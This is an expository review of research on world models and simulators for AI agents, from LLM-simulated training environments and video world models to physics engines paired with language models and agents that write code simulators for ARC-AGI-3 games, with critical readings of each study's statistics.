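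This saves little real experience by itself, since the simulator had already learned from 40,000 or 70,000 real attempts. It would be worthwhile if developers reused one simulator for many agents. The Decoder's *LLMs could serve as world models for training AI agents, study finds* connects the study to Sutton's call for agents that learn from their own experience, but notes that the study does not address his main concern, learning continually without forgetting.

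Simia avoids the need for that real experience. In *Simulating Environments with Reasoning Models for Agent Training*, Li, Inan and colleagues (2025) gave a language model an environment's tool specifications, rules and output format, along with one example of a completed task. The model then wrote new attempts, including the user's requests, the agent's reasoning and actions, and the environment's replies. If the agent looked up a customer's record, the model made up a plausible one. Simple programs repaired malformed tool calls and discarded attempts that used tools that don't exist. GPT-5 and o4-mini expanded about 5,000 example attempts at customer service tasks into 90,000.

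On the airline and retail parts of τ²-Bench, training on the simulated attempts raised Qwen3-8B from 23.8 to 49.3 percent, while training on the original 5,000 examples raised it only to 35.7. The larger Qwen2.5-32B rose from 36.9 to 58.9 percent, above GPT-4o at 54.2. Even with equal numbers of examples, training on the simulated ones gave better results on τ²-Bench and about the same results on two other benchmarks. However, GPT-5 and o4-mini wrote the agent's decisions as well as the environment's replies, so the Qwen models may have gained mainly by imitating stronger models. They still scored below both GPT-5 (67.6 percent) and o4-mini (63.2 percent).

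A second experiment gives clearer evidence about the simulated environment because the student took its own actions. Li, Inan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B by reinforcement learning on office tasks that involve one application, such as a calendar, and tested it on tasks that involve two or three. In one version, the student trained in the real software environment. In the other, o4-mini generated the environment's replies and decided whether the student had succeeded.

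| Training of Qwen2.5-7B | Two applications (%) | Three applications (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated attempts only | 57.8 | 27.3 |
| Then practice in the real environment | 60.8 | 28.6 |
| Then practice in the simulated environment | 64.7 | 34.5 |

Li, Inan and colleagues attribute the better results from training in the simulated environment to the quality of its feedback. When the student failed to schedule a meeting, the real environment returned a fixed, brief error message, but o4-mini, which simulated the environment, explained that the meeting overlapped with a lunch break. The simulation helped in that case by departing from the real environment, and o4-mini was in effect a tutor. The advantage is also small. Nearly all the published scores fit a test of 51 two-application tasks and 55 three-application tasks, so the simulated environment's lead comes to about two tasks in the first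 group and three in the second.

### Video models

The simulators in these tests write text, but others predict video. In *World Reasoning Arena*, Gao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested nine video simulators. Some were commercial video generators, such as KLING and MiniMax, and others, such as Nvidia's Cosmos, were built to predict the effects of actions.

The first test measured whether a model could follow a sequence of instructions. A vision-language model, which takes both images and text, judged the results. Models did better with instructions to someone or something in the scene than with changes to the scene itself, such as rain starting on a forest road and then getting heavier. MiniMax had the best score for changes to the scene, at 51.7 percent.

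In the test of long rollouts, each model continued the same video through nine rounds of actions, and every model's output became less consistent. The consistency of WAN 2.1, an open video generator, fell from about 90 percent to about 30 percent, and most of the models were below 75 percent after the fifth or sixth round. PAN, a model from the same group at the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, remained the most consistent.

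The last test measured whether the predictions help an agent plan. The planner, OpenAI's reasoning model o3 or a similar model, proposed several actions for a robot. The video model predicted the result of each, and the planner picked the action whose predicted result looked closest to the goal. The test used 15 household scenes and 47 tabletop puzzles, such as arranging blocks in a line. With PAN, the success rate rose by 26.7 percentage points in the household scenes (about four tasks) and 23.4 points on the tabletop puzzles (about eleven). With the other three models, the change ranged from one task fewer to five more.

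PAN also scored highest at predicting the result of a single action, with 56.1 percent against 31.1 percent for the next best. This fits the view that look-ahead starts to help once predictions are good enough. But four extra tasks out of 15 is weak evidence, and the group was testing its own model. The group also didn't let the planner without a video model use the same amount of computation in another way.

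### Errors that matter to the decision

All these accuracy scores count errors without regard to their consequences. *MemWM* (2026) argues that exact match and word overlap are inadequate for this reason and uses a structured comparison of the predicted and real states.

A predicted state can be close in meaning to the real one and still omit something the agent needs. *Beyond State Consistency* (2026) gives the example of a predicted WebShop page that reproduces most of the real page but omits the product the agent is looking for, so the agent fails. The paper proposes judging a simulator by whether an agent would make the same decision on seeing the predicted state as on seeing the real one.

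The survey *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* describes a training method of this kind, called BehR. It takes a recorded action a and a fixed reference agent whose policy is π. The simulator's reward for predicting the state ŝ when the real state was s is

−| log π(a | ŝ) − log π(a | s) |.

Suppose the reference agent has an 80 percent probability of clicking the right product on the real page. If the predicted page is worded differently but the probability is still 70 percent, the simulator scores about −0.13. If the predicted page omits the product and the probability drops to 2 percent, it scores about −3.7. According to the survey, this method substantially improved consistency over whole tasks but left exact-match accuracy unchanged. However, the measure depends on the quality of the reference agent. If that agent ignores refund conditions, a simulator can omit them without penalty.

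Yang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-Based World Models Can Make Decisions Solely, But Rigorous Evaluations are Needed*, tested GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on 31 small text environments, with tasks from washing clothes to forging a key. They found that success depended mostly on accuracy at a few key steps, and that a task's length was a weaker guide to its difficulty. A simulator that is right 95 percent of the time may therefore be useless to an agent booking a ticket if its errors fall on the step where the ticket becomes non-refundable.

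They also point out that a low success rate doesn't show whether the simulator or the search around it is to blame.

### An exact simulator as an optional tool

In *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight*, Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues removed this ambiguity by using exact copies of the environment as the simulator.

The study tested nine vision-language models on four kinds of task: crossing a grid without falling through the ice (Frozen Lake), pushing boxes onto targets (Sokoban), navigating a room seen in the first person, and moving objects with a robot arm. Each model worked in three modes. In the first, it did not know about the simulator. In the second, its instructions described the simulator and it could choose whether to use it. In the third, it had to simulate each action before taking it.

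The table compares the first two modes. The usage rate is the share of attempts in which the model called the simulator at least once.

| Model | Success, simulator hidden | Success, simulator optional | Usage rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.27 | 0.22 | 27 |
| GPT-4o | 0.40 | 0.36 | 18 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.41 | 0.43 | 61 |
| GPT-5 | 0.47 | 0.48 | 21 |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 0.35 | 0.27 | 100 |
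| Llama-4-Scout | 0.42 | 0.38 | 66 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.20 | 0.20 | 7 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 0.40 | 0.34 | 53 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 0.37 | 0.33 | 22 |

The two GPT-5 models improved slightly and Qwen2.5-VL-7B did not get worse, but every other model did. Forcing the models to simulate reduced performance further, and average success fell on every task.

The usage rates suggest that each model made 684 attempts, with 64 each for Frozen Lake and Sokoban, 300 for navigation and 256 for the robot arm. With that many attempts, a difference of 0.01 is not meaningful, and one of 0.04 could be chance for any single model. The drop of 0.08 for Llama-4-Maverick, which used the simulator in nearly every attempt, is about three standard errors and hard to attribute to chance.

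GPT-5's results also varied by task, which its average doesn't show. With the simulator available, its success rate rose from 0.77 to 0.89 on Frozen Lake and from 0.06 to 0.14 on Sokoban. Both games have simple rules, and one bad move can be fatal, so look-ahead ought to help. But the gains amount to only about eight more wins on Frozen Lake and five on Sokoban, and a slight decline in the much larger navigation set nearly offset them in the average. GPT-5 also didn't use the simulator in 79 percent of its attempts, so the average is a poor measure of how it performed when it did.

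Qian and colleagues ran a second set of tests on questions about images, such as how a scene would look from another angle. The simulator was WAN 2.1, the video model that deteriorated badly in the test by Gao and colleagues, so poor results could be due to the simulator. Access to the simulator made almost no difference to accuracy, and most models hardly used it. GPT-5 never used it, but its score on each of the four question sets still changed by about one percentage point when it was given access, so differences of about that size can arise for other reasons.

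### Where the agents went wrong

The copies were exact, so the losses on the four agent tasks must come from how the agents used them. The theoretical guarantee that exact look-ahead can't hurt did not apply, because it also requires correct values and simulation that uses no resources.

Qian and colleagues used GPT-4o to help classify the cases in which the simulator had changed the outcome. They describe three points at which the agents failed:

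- Input: the agent has to decide when to simulate and which action to try. Many models never asked, or asked when there was nothing to learn.
- Meaning: the agent has to interpret the result. With the image questions, a vague request often produced an ambiguous picture, which then misled the model further.
- Action: the agent has to turn what it learned into progress. On the agent tasks, the models often repeated the same actions or kept revising their plans without carrying any of them out.

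They also noticed that agents tended to use the simulator to confirm a single guess. For example, a traveller's agent that has already settled on flight A might simulate booking only that flight, see a confirmation page, and become more confident in its choice. It would do better to simulate booking flight B as well and compare the results. WebDreamer's program forces its model to make this kind of comparison.

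Attempts with more simulator calls were less likely to succeed. This doesn't show that calling the simulator causes failure, since models probably call it more often when a task is hard. The forced mode provides better evidence because the researchers, not the model, decided when to simulate.

Agents in the forced mode may have done worse partly because they ran out of turns. In the algorithm that Qian and colleagues publish, every attempt has a fixed number of turns, and a simulated action uses one just as a real action does. If the experiments followed this algorithm, an agent that had to simulate every action first could take only half as many real actions. The turn limit could then also explain some of the link between frequent simulator calls and failure. An agent that simulates on a computer before moving a robot usually wouldn't have this limit.

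The study by Qian and colleagues is also limited to nine models from 2025 or earlier, and it leaves out Claude and Gemini because of the cost. None of the models had been trained in when to call a simulator. They had only instructions and demonstrations in the prompt. Deng and colleagues have since trained a model to decide when to plan, and Qian and colleagues recommend reinforcement learning that rewards useful and varied queries. Their result is therefore strong evidence that access to an accurate simulator isn't enough for a model that hasn't been trained in when to use it, but weak evidence about what a trained model could do.

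Another possible remedy is to reserve simulation for decisions that are hard to reverse. In the WebShop experiment, where every agent gained from checking its purchases, the harness triggered simulation only before the purchase, the one irreversible action. The agent also had no choice in the forced mode of Qian and colleagues, but it had to simulate every step, including harmless ones. Both results are consistent with this remedy, though the tasks and simulators differ too much for a direct comparison.

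### A simulator that also reports what it doesn't know

Kumar, Kumar and colleagues cite these failures as one reason to change what a world model tells the agent. In *Towards a Belief-Based World Model for LLM Agents*, published in September 2026, they argue that the agent also needs direct access to the world model's belief about the present, which is the probability of each possible state given everything the agent has seen and done:

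b<sub>t</sub> = P(s<sub>t</sub> | o<sub>1</sub>, …, o<sub>t</sub>, a<sub>1</sub>, …, a<sub>t−1</sub>).

An agent could in principle work this out by sampling many futures and noting how they differ, but that is inefficient and mixes uncertainty about the present with randomness in what happens next. In the paper's example of the car changing lanes, suppose there is a 5 percent chance of another car in the blind spot. Ten sampled futures would all look safe about 60 percent of the time, while a belief query would return the 5 percent directly.

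Kumar and colleagues tested the idea in ALFWorld, ScienceWorld (also called SciWorld) and BabyAI, a grid world in which the agent sees only what is in front of it. The agent could ask where an object was and receive a list of possible places with their probabilities. In ALFWorld, every place where the game may put the object starts with the same probability. If there are ten such places and the agent searches two without finding the object, the probability for each of the others rises from 10 to 12.5 percent.

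The study compared four versions of each agent: one with no help, one with belief queries, one with a checker that warns it of invalid actions, and one with both aids. The models were Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-14B and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The version with both aids beat the one with no help in every case and generally beat the versions with only one aid.

The gains depended on how hard the task was for the model. Sonnet 4.6 already solved most of ALFWorld and ScienceWorld, where belief queries only made it slightly faster. On BabyAI, which it had not mastered, the queries improved its results substantially, so in this case at least, a fairly recent model still benefited from outside help keeping track of its surroundings. The checker made little difference there because Sonnet rarely tried invalid actions.

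Two further experiments with the smaller models were meant to identify what was helping. One replaced the belief with a plain memory of what the agent had already seen, so a question about an undiscovered object returned only that nobody had found it yet. The memory helped in some settings, but the belief was consistently better.

The other experiment changed ALFWorld to make objects much more likely to be in some places than others. The probability of the k-th likeliest place was proportional to 1/k<sup>1.25</sup>. With ten possible places, the likeliest would hold the object 42 percent of the time. An agent that searched in order of likelihood would check about three places on average, compared with five or six in random order. Consistent with this, agents that received the probabilities finished sooner than agents that received the same places in random order without them, although both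 had solved about the same share of tasks by the end.

The researchers wrote the beliefs by hand, using their knowledge of how the games place objects, which probably accounts for part of the benefit. In one ALFWorld task, Sonnet had to heat an egg that the game had put in the garbage can. With only the checker, it used up all its actions searching places such as drawers and shelves, including some where the game never puts eggs. With belief queries, it received a list that left out the impossible places and included the garbage can, and it found the egg. An agent in an unfamiliar kitchen or on an unfamiliar website would have to learn such a list. The checker is also a very limited simulator that reports only whether an action is allowed, not what state follows, so the experiments don't test whether beliefs would have helped the agents that misused an exact simulator.

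## Experiments with physics engines and human physical reasoning

Agents with an exact copy of their environment often did worse than agents without one. Physics is a good subject for finding out why, because engineers have dependable programs for computing how objects move, and psychologists have long studied when people seem to simulate physical events and when they take shortcuts.

### The physics engine in the head

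A physics engine starts from a complete description of a scene, computes what the scene will look like a fraction of a second later, and repeats. In 2013 the cognitive scientists Peter Battaglia, Jessica Hamrick and Joshua Tenenbaum proposed that people predict physical events by running quick, approximate simulations in an "intuitive physics engine".

*The Scope and Limits of Simulation in Cognitive Models* (Davis and Marcus, 2014) describes the experiments behind the proposal. In one, people looked at a tower of blocks on a screen and judged whether it was stable and, if not, which way it would fall. In others, they saw a table with several towers of red and green blocks. The researchers told them where something would strike the table, and they judged whether more red or more green blocks would fall off.

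Battaglia and his colleagues compared these judgements with a computer model that used the Open Dynamics Engine, which *Life and Understanding* describes as a library of routines for simulating rigid objects. Because people see positions imprecisely, the model runs the simulation many times from slightly different starting positions and counts the outcomes. Suppose a block's centre of mass lies 1 cm inside the edge of its support, and an observer's estimate of its position has a typical error (standard deviation) of 1 cm. The block stays up in a single exact simulation but falls in about 16 percent of simulations that include this error, so the observer should be fairly confident but not certain that it will stay up.

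People's answers were consistent with this model. *When it all falls down*, another study of block towers, notes that a single exact simulation doesn't always match human judgements well, so the noise matters. Researchers later found similar agreement between simulations and human judgements for bouncing and colliding balls, and *Modeling human intuitions about liquid flow with particle-based simulation* extends the approach to liquids.

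People's predictions can match a simulation's even if people reach them by another method. *A dedicated mental resource for intuitive physics* accepts that people's predictions match noisy simulations on a variety of tasks, but leaves open the possibility that people use general rules instead. The puzzle of the two water glasses is better evidence that the simulation itself can help. Of the 20 people who answered without picturing the glasses, 19 got it wrong, while people who imagined tilting them did much better.

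### Where a rule works better

Davis, a computer scientist, and Marcus, a psychologist, accept that people sometimes simulate but think simulation is at most a small part of physical reasoning. In one of their examples, someone closes a box full of objects and shakes it violently. To predict by simulation that the objects will still be inside, a person would have to follow every collision, and the work grows with the number of objects and the complexity of their shapes. A person who knows that things in a closed container stay there can answer immediately.

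In another example, an eel is swimming in a closed tank. A simulation would need a model of how eels swim, which most people lack, and would have to try all kinds of movements to confirm that none gets the eel out. The same rule works without this information.

Sometimes the most useful information for predicting a physical event is non-physical. For example, a pitcher's known accuracy predicts where a baseball will go better than a simulation based on a rough impression of the ball's speed and angle. Someone who ran that simulation would conclude that the pitch probably won't come near the batter.

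Davis and Marcus also argue that people make errors that a correct engine with noisy vision wouldn't make. People are systematically wrong about balance beams, which obey the same mechanics as towers of blocks. When asked about a swinging pendulum whose string is cut, they are fairly good at placing a bucket to catch the bob but very bad at drawing its path. If they were simulating the full path, they should be able to do both.

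*A dedicated mental resource for intuitive physics* partly answers this objection by noting that simulations with deliberate simplifications can reproduce some human errors. But allowing such simplifications makes the theory harder to test unless researchers can predict which ones people will use.

Later theories combine the two methods. Wang, Bigelow and colleagues (2026), in *Integrating Simulation and Chain-of-thought Reasoning in Multimodal-Language Models For Physical Reasoning*, describe a 2023 proposal by Smith, Battaglia and Tenenbaum in which a person facing a task T chooses the strategy S with the highest expected value of

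U(S, T) − C(S, T),

where U is how useful the strategy is and C is the mental effort it takes. For the shaken box, the rule is both accurate and nearly effortless, so it wins. For an unsteady tower, no simple rule may be accurate enough, and simulation is worth the effort.

Sosa, Gershman and Ullman proposed in 2025 that people can also combine rules and simulation within a task, simulating only the parts that rules can't settle. Someone predicting where a ball will end up might simulate its bounces off nearby obstacles and ignore everything the ball can't reach. An AI system that worked this way would need less computation than one that simulated the whole scene.

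### Mind's Eye

An early attempt to give a language model a physics engine appears in *Mind's Eye* (Liu, Wei and colleagues, 2022). Its main example is a question about two baseballs, X and Y, dropped from the same height. X is heavier, and the question asks which one falls faster. The language model alone answered that the heavier ball does, because it has more mass "and therefore more gravity". *Mind's Eye* deals with such a question in four steps:

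1. The system passes the question to a second language model, which specialises in turning text into code.
2. That model writes the code for a scene with two balls of different mass at the same height.
3. MuJoCo, a physics engine now owned by DeepMind, runs the scene and returns the result. Without air resistance, the balls land together.
4. The system adds this result to the prompt, and the original language model answers the question.

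The method requires no further training of the language model that gives the answer. Liu and colleagues tested it on 39 tasks about subjects such as friction, free fall and collisions. The largest version of GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, answered 24 percent of the questions correctly without worked examples and 38.2 percent with a few. Across the models tested, they report that simulation raised accuracy by an average of 27.9 percentage points without examples and 46.0 with them. Small models with the physics engine did about as well as models 100 times larger without it.

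These gains are large but dated. A chatbot of late 2026 would almost certainly know that the two baseballs land together, so the engine would add nothing to that question. The method also leaves the language model little to do after the simulation. In this case, the prompt already contains the result that both balls landed at the same moment, and the model only has to restate it. The experiment shows that supplying a correct result can make up for missing knowledge, but not that simulation improves the reasoning of a model that already has the knowledge.

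### Which questions benefit

Wang and colleagues compared simulation with chain of thought on questions about short videos. The videos showed either balls bouncing and colliding or colored fluids running through an hourglass-like set of sticks and containers. Some questions were about a property, such as whether two fluids are equally dense. Others were about what would happen next, or about counterfactuals, such as which container the light blue fluid would reach if someone removed the pink stick.

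Their simulator was LTX-Video, a video generator fine-tuned for the purpose, so it can make mistakes that a physics engine wouldn't. For a counterfactual question, a language model first lists the changes to the scene, and an image generator edits the starting picture, for example by removing the stick. LTX-Video then generates a video from the edited picture, and a vision-language model uses the video to answer a simplified question about which container the fluid reaches.

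Simulation beat chain of thought on the counterfactual questions about fluids, by 10 percentage points with Gemini 3 Pro and by 17 points with the much smaller Qwen3-VL-4B. Chain of thought led by 27 points on property questions about bouncing balls, but Wang and colleagues don't attribute that figure to a particular model. Results were mixed on questions about what happens next.

This pattern makes sense. The original video can't show what happens without the pink stick, so the outcome has to be predicted, and a fluid's route through several obstacles is hard to work out in words. But the original video contains evidence about how dense a fluid is or how well a ball bounces. A generator that starts from a picture has to guess these properties, so its video may look plausible but be worse evidence of them than the original.

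The 10-point lead with Gemini is uncertain because it comes from only 116 counterfactual questions about fluids. It amounts to about 12 questions, and the standard error is roughly 6.5 points if the two scores are treated as independent. The lead also seems to depend on the reasoning effort setting. After watching the simulated video, Gemini answered 54.1 percent of these questions correctly with low effort but only 43.5 percent with high effort. If the main comparison used low effort, as seems likely, chain of thought scored about 44 percent, and high effort would have eliminated the lead. On counterfactual questions about bouncing balls, effort made almost no difference (45.1 percent with low effort and 44.0 percent with high).

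The comparison also didn't hold compute equal. Wang and colleagues treat simulation as the more compute-intensive method, and they didn't test whether chain of thought would do as well with the same amount of compute, for instance by voting among several answers.

A small neural network chooses between simulation and chain of thought for each question. For each training question, the base model tried both methods five times, and the network learned to predict simulation's share of the successes. If simulation succeeded four times and chain of thought once, the target was 4/(4 + 1), or 0.8. The network selects simulation when its output exceeds 0.53, which includes a 0.03 penalty for simulation's cost. With Gemini, it sent 48 percent of counterfactual questions to simulation, compared with 28 percent of property questions, although it was not given the question types. The combined system had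 the best average accuracy.

Gemini couldn't judge for itself whether a question required simulation. When Wang and colleagues asked it to, it nearly always chose chain of thought. Agents with an exact copy of their environment had a similar problem. But the choice seems learnable without much compute, since a network trained on the successes and failures of the 4-billion-parameter Qwen model also worked for Gemini.

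Simulation therefore looks most useful for questions about a particular unobserved scene when the outcome depends on details that no simple rule covers. A general rule is better for answering the question about the eel in the tank, and looking at the evidence is better for judging the density of a filmed fluid.

### Why a correct engine doesn't guarantee a correct answer

A physics engine, even one that never miscalculates, computes only what follows from the scene it is given. Someone has to describe that scene correctly, choose a useful experiment and draw the right conclusion from the result, and language models have had trouble with all three.

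*SimLM* (Memery, Lapata and Subr, 2023) tested a model's use of simulation results. The model had to choose a ball's starting height and horizontal speed so that the third bounce would land within 1 m of a point 50 m away. Davis and Marcus had pointed out that simulation suits prediction better than tasks of this kind, because the engine runs forward from a starting state, which these tasks leave unknown. The model proposed values, received the simulated result, criticised its attempt and tried again, up to five times.

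On flat ground, GPT-3.5 missed by 19.2 m on average when it answered once without the simulator and by 20.2 m when it used the simulator's feedback. With two worked examples, these average errors fell to 16.4 m and 15.4 m, respectively. Google's PaLM 2 benefited more, and its error with two examples fell from 22.4 to 15.0 m. On wavy ground, feedback combined with two examples reduced GPT-3.5's error from 40.2 to 29.1 m.

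Yet one simulated throw is enough to solve the flat version exactly, because for a fixed height the distance to the third bounce is proportional to the speed. If the first throw reaches 40 m, increasing the speed by a quarter gives 50 m. A simulator is much more useful to a reasoner that can generalize from one result in this way. The 2023 models evidently didn't, and so missed by 15 m or more after several correct simulations.

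*PhysMent* (Chan, Jha and colleagues, 2026) is a more recent and more demanding test. Seven models had to answer questions about 105 scenes in classical mechanics, and they had 26 tools for experimenting in MuJoCo, such as tools to apply a force, advance time or read a speed. One task is to find the coefficient of friction between a block and a ramp by tilting the ramp until the block slides. Each model was told how many rounds of tool use it had, and running out of rounds without answering counted as wrong.

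The table gives the percentage of scenes answered correctly. The last column is the average share of the available rounds that each model used.

| Model | 5 rounds | 10 rounds | 15 rounds | 20 rounds | Rounds used (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 29.5 | 50.4 | 51.4 | 66.7 | 58 |
| GPT-5.5 | 51.4 | 49.5 | 48.6 | 50.5 | 46 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 40.5 | 39.6 | 42.3 | 40.5 | 35 |
| Kimi K-2.5 | 27.4 | 37.1 | 46.7 | 56.2 | 80 |
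| GLM-5 | 46.7 | 37.7 | 48.6 | 48.6 | 76 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 42.3 | 51.4 | 48.6 | 53.3 | 58 |
| Qwen 3.5 | 26.7 | 24.8 | 35.2 | 27.6 | 72 |

More rounds roughly doubled the scores of Gemini and Kimi but didn't reliably help the others. Some of the gain may come from having time to submit an answer. Chan and colleagues suggest that extra rounds led stronger models to second-guess themselves, citing a slight decline for GPT-5.5 and Claude. But neither model's score varied by more than 3 points, which is within the standard error of about 5 points for a score near 50 percent on 105 scenes. A simpler explanation for Claude's flat scores is that it usually answered after about a third of its rounds, so a higher limit changed little.

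Models that relied more on the simulator were not always more accurate. Chan and colleagues measured the share of numbers in each model's reasoning that came from a tool result. GLM-5 had the highest share, at 74 percent, and DeepSeek R1 had the lowest, at 51 percent, but DeepSeek R1 was slightly more accurate on average (48.5 percent, against 45.2 percent for GLM-5).

In one attempt, DeepSeek had to find the friction coefficient by experiment, but it calculated the ramp's angle from the positions of the objects and submitted an answer after two of its five rounds, without ever tilting the ramp. In another, Qwen had to measure how long a pendulum takes to swing back and forth. It failed to set the pendulum moving, simulated a tenth of a second, and then used the textbook formula. The formula gave an acceptable answer, so an experiment can be the less efficient method even when an engine is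 available.

A badly described scene caused a different kind of failure. Kimi simulated pushing two blocks with equal force to see which would travel further. The low-friction block moved 0.1 m and the high-friction block moved 4 m. MuJoCo had worked properly, but whoever built the scene had entered the wrong friction values. Kimi noted that the result contradicted physics but relied on the simulation and gave the wrong answer. Similarly, GPT-5.5 used a simulated disk's mass of about 3.14 kg instead of the 2 kg given in the question, so it calculated the disk's energy as 19.6 joules instead of the correct 12.5.

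These may not be failures of the models. Trusting the simulator is reasonable in a benchmark about learning from one. Elsewhere, the answer key was wrong. One question asked which of two ropes was under more tension, and GLM-5 correctly named the rope, but the key listed the weight hanging from it. Chan and colleagues also found 33 scenes where their automatic grader had rejected acceptable answers. The top score of 66.7 percent is therefore a poor estimate of what these models can do in physics.

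Chan and colleagues' explanation for the hardest scenes, that models struggle more with long procedures than with concepts, is also doubtful. All seven models did badly on 15 scenes that involve one physical concept but require a long experiment, with GPT-5.5 scoring 36.7 percent and Claude 25 percent. But all seven did better on another 15 scenes that require equally adaptive experiments and at least two concepts, where GPT-5.5 scored 66.7 percent and Claude 71.7 percent. Something else about the first group must have made it hard.

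PhysMent compares different models and different numbers of rounds, but it does not compare performance with and without a simulator. It can therefore show how models misuse an engine, but not whether they would have done better by reasoning alone.

### Turning simulation results into events

An engine's raw output is hard to use because it lists the position and speed of every object at every moment. In *Discovering High Level Patterns from Simulation Traces*, Memery and Subr (2026) convert this record into a short list of events, such as "ball collision" or "cushion rebound" in a game of pool.

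A small program detects each event. The one for bounces, for example, looks for an object that switches from moving down to moving up. A language model writes many candidate programs, and an evolutionary search keeps and modifies the best. The search favors programs that give similar event lists for similar simulations and that detect something the existing programs miss. It produces a library of 12 detectors for each environment.

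Memery and Subr tested the method on three sets of puzzles. In PHYRE, the model places a ball to make two other objects touch. In I-PHYRE, it removes supports at the right times to make an object fall, and in PoolTool it chooses a shot to pocket the nine-ball. The model has up to ten attempts at each puzzle. After a failed attempt, it receives either images of what happened or the first image and a list of events. The table gives success rates in percent, with event names chosen by people.

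| Model | PHYRE, images | PHYRE, events | I-PHYRE, images | I-PHYRE, events | PoolTool, images | PoolTool, events |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3.5 2B | 8.1 | 9.3 | 21.1 | 36.1 | 33.3 | 70.0 |
| Qwen-3.5 9B | 9.1 | 14.6 | 25.5 | 40.3 | 36.2 | 74.5 |
| Qwen-3.6 27B | 13.2 | 22.2 | 45.4 | 55.5 | 49.4 | 86.5 |

Events helped in every case, although the gain for the smallest model on PHYRE is within the noise. At pool, a model with 2 billion parameters that received events beat one with 27 billion that received images. The simulator was the same in both conditions, so the improvement must come from how the results reached the model. Events also took fewer tokens to describe a game of pool, about 960 compared with 5,505 for images.

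No model in this comparison received the raw numbers as text, so the experiment doesn't show that events are better than numbers. Part of the gain could come from replacing pictures with words, since small models may read pictures poorly. Having detectors also seems to matter more than the search used to find them. A 35-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 73 percent with a library that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol wrote directly for PoolTool, compared with 81 percent with the evolved library and 46 percent with images.

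PHYRE remained difficult, and even the largest model solved less than a quarter of the puzzles. The fact that the ball rolled off a ledge and missed its target isn't enough to determine where to place it next time.

Memery and Subr also tried leaving that step to an ordinary search algorithm. A language model translates a request, such as bouncing the cue ball off two cushions and then pocketing the orange ball, into a program that scores simulated shots. The algorithm tries up to 1,000 shots in the simulator and keeps the one with the highest score. Because the program gives partial credit to shots that achieve some of the goal, the search succeeded more often than one that only distinguished success from failure. The language model doesn't have to interpret simulation results, but it must state the goal correctly, since the search will optimise whatever the program rewards.

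## Benchmark results from agents that write their own simulators

An agent in an unfamiliar environment has no ready-made simulator, so researchers have had agents write their own. Each simulator is a program that the agent corrects whenever it fails to reproduce what the agent has observed. Such agents have come close to the maximum score on the public games of ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of games without instructions. But in the most direct test so far, a strong coding agent did nearly as well when it only had to keep written notes instead of a simulator.

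### How an agent turns observations into a simulator

In a simplified version of LS20, one of the ARC-AGI-3 games, the board has five rows and five columns. The player starts in the bottom left corner with an orange key. A blue door is in the bottom right corner, and a white tile is in the centre. The agent has four numbered buttons and doesn't know what they do or how to win.

The agent first presses each button and finds that they move the player up, down, left and right. It moves the player to the door, where nothing happens. It then writes a program that takes a board and a button and returns the next board. In the first version of the program, the key never changes color.

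While exploring, the agent steps on the white tile and the key turns blue. It checks its program by replaying every recorded move, and the program gets them all right except the last, where it predicted an orange key. The agent could add a rule that stepping on row 3, column 3 turns the key blue, but that would be useless on a level with the tile somewhere else. It uses a simpler rule, that stepping on any white tile turns the key blue, which assumes that the game reuses its mechanics. Both rules fit the record equally well, so passing the check doesn't prove that a rule is correct.

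On the next level, the tile is in the top left corner, and the agent plans by running the program. The shortest solution takes 12 moves, four to the tile and eight to the door. There are nearly 17 million sequences of 12 button presses but only 50 states, because the player can be in 25 places with a key of one of two colors. A search that recognises repeated states can therefore check them all in an instant, without using any real moves. The agent then carries out the plan, compares each new board with the prediction, and stops to revise the program if they differ.

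*Schema* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the same sequence in the real LS20, with a harness built around this method. The agent's program predicted an orange key, but the key was blue. In a replay of the 139 recorded moves, the program predicted 138 correctly. After the repair, it predicted all 139 correctly, and a search through 795 distinct states found a 15-move solution.

Two systems from 2024 established the approach. WorldCoder, by Tang, Key and Ellis, builds a Python program from its interactions with an environment and revises the program when it conflicts with them. The system in *Generating Code World Models*, by Dainese and colleagues, writes its program from previously recorded attempts and uses Monte Carlo tree search to look for a better version. As Zeng and colleagues explain, both systems use the language model inside a fixed learning procedure and typically start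 with a ready-made description of the state. In Schema, the model has to identify the objects itself and decide when to experiment, revise or plan. Meta's Code World Model (2025), despite its similar name, is a language model trained to predict how a program's variables change as the program runs. It simulates code instead of writing code that simulates an environment.

### The ARC-AGI-3 games and their score

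*ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) is designed to test how efficiently an agent learns something new. Each game shows a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colors and has at least six levels. The player can press a few keys, undo a move or click on a cell, but gets no explanation of the controls, the rules or the goal. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation kept only games that at least two of them completed.

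The score is called Relative Human Action Efficiency. If the human baseline for a level is h actions and the agent completes it in a actions, the level earns

S = min( 1.15, (h/a)<sup>2</sup> ).

(The foundation's own formula also squares the cap, which makes little difference.) An agent that needs twice as many actions as the baseline scores 25 percent, and one that needs ten times as many scores 1 percent. Each level is weighted by its number, so level 2 counts twice as much as level 1 and level 3 three times as much. In a six-level game, an agent that matches the baseline on the first four levels and then fails scores (1 + 2 + 3 + 4)/21, or 48 percent. If it needed twice as many actions on each of those levels, it would score 12 percent.

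A score of 100 percent is well above average human performance, because each level's baseline comes from roughly the median player among those who completed it. In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48 percent on the public games.

Only actions in the game count toward the score, so an agent can reason for hours, write code and try thousands of moves in its own simulator without penalty. This makes the benchmark a favorable test for simulation, since trial and error in the game lowers the score while the usual penalty for computation is absent.

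### Rodionov's first agent

*Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents* (Rodionov, May 2026) describes an agent that follows the full method. The agent uses Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, with templates for the simulator and planner, programs that check them against past observations, and repeated prompts to simplify the code. With GPT-5.5 at high reasoning effort, it completed 15 of the 25 public games and averaged 58.12 percent. With GPT-5.4, it completed eight and averaged 41.29 percent.

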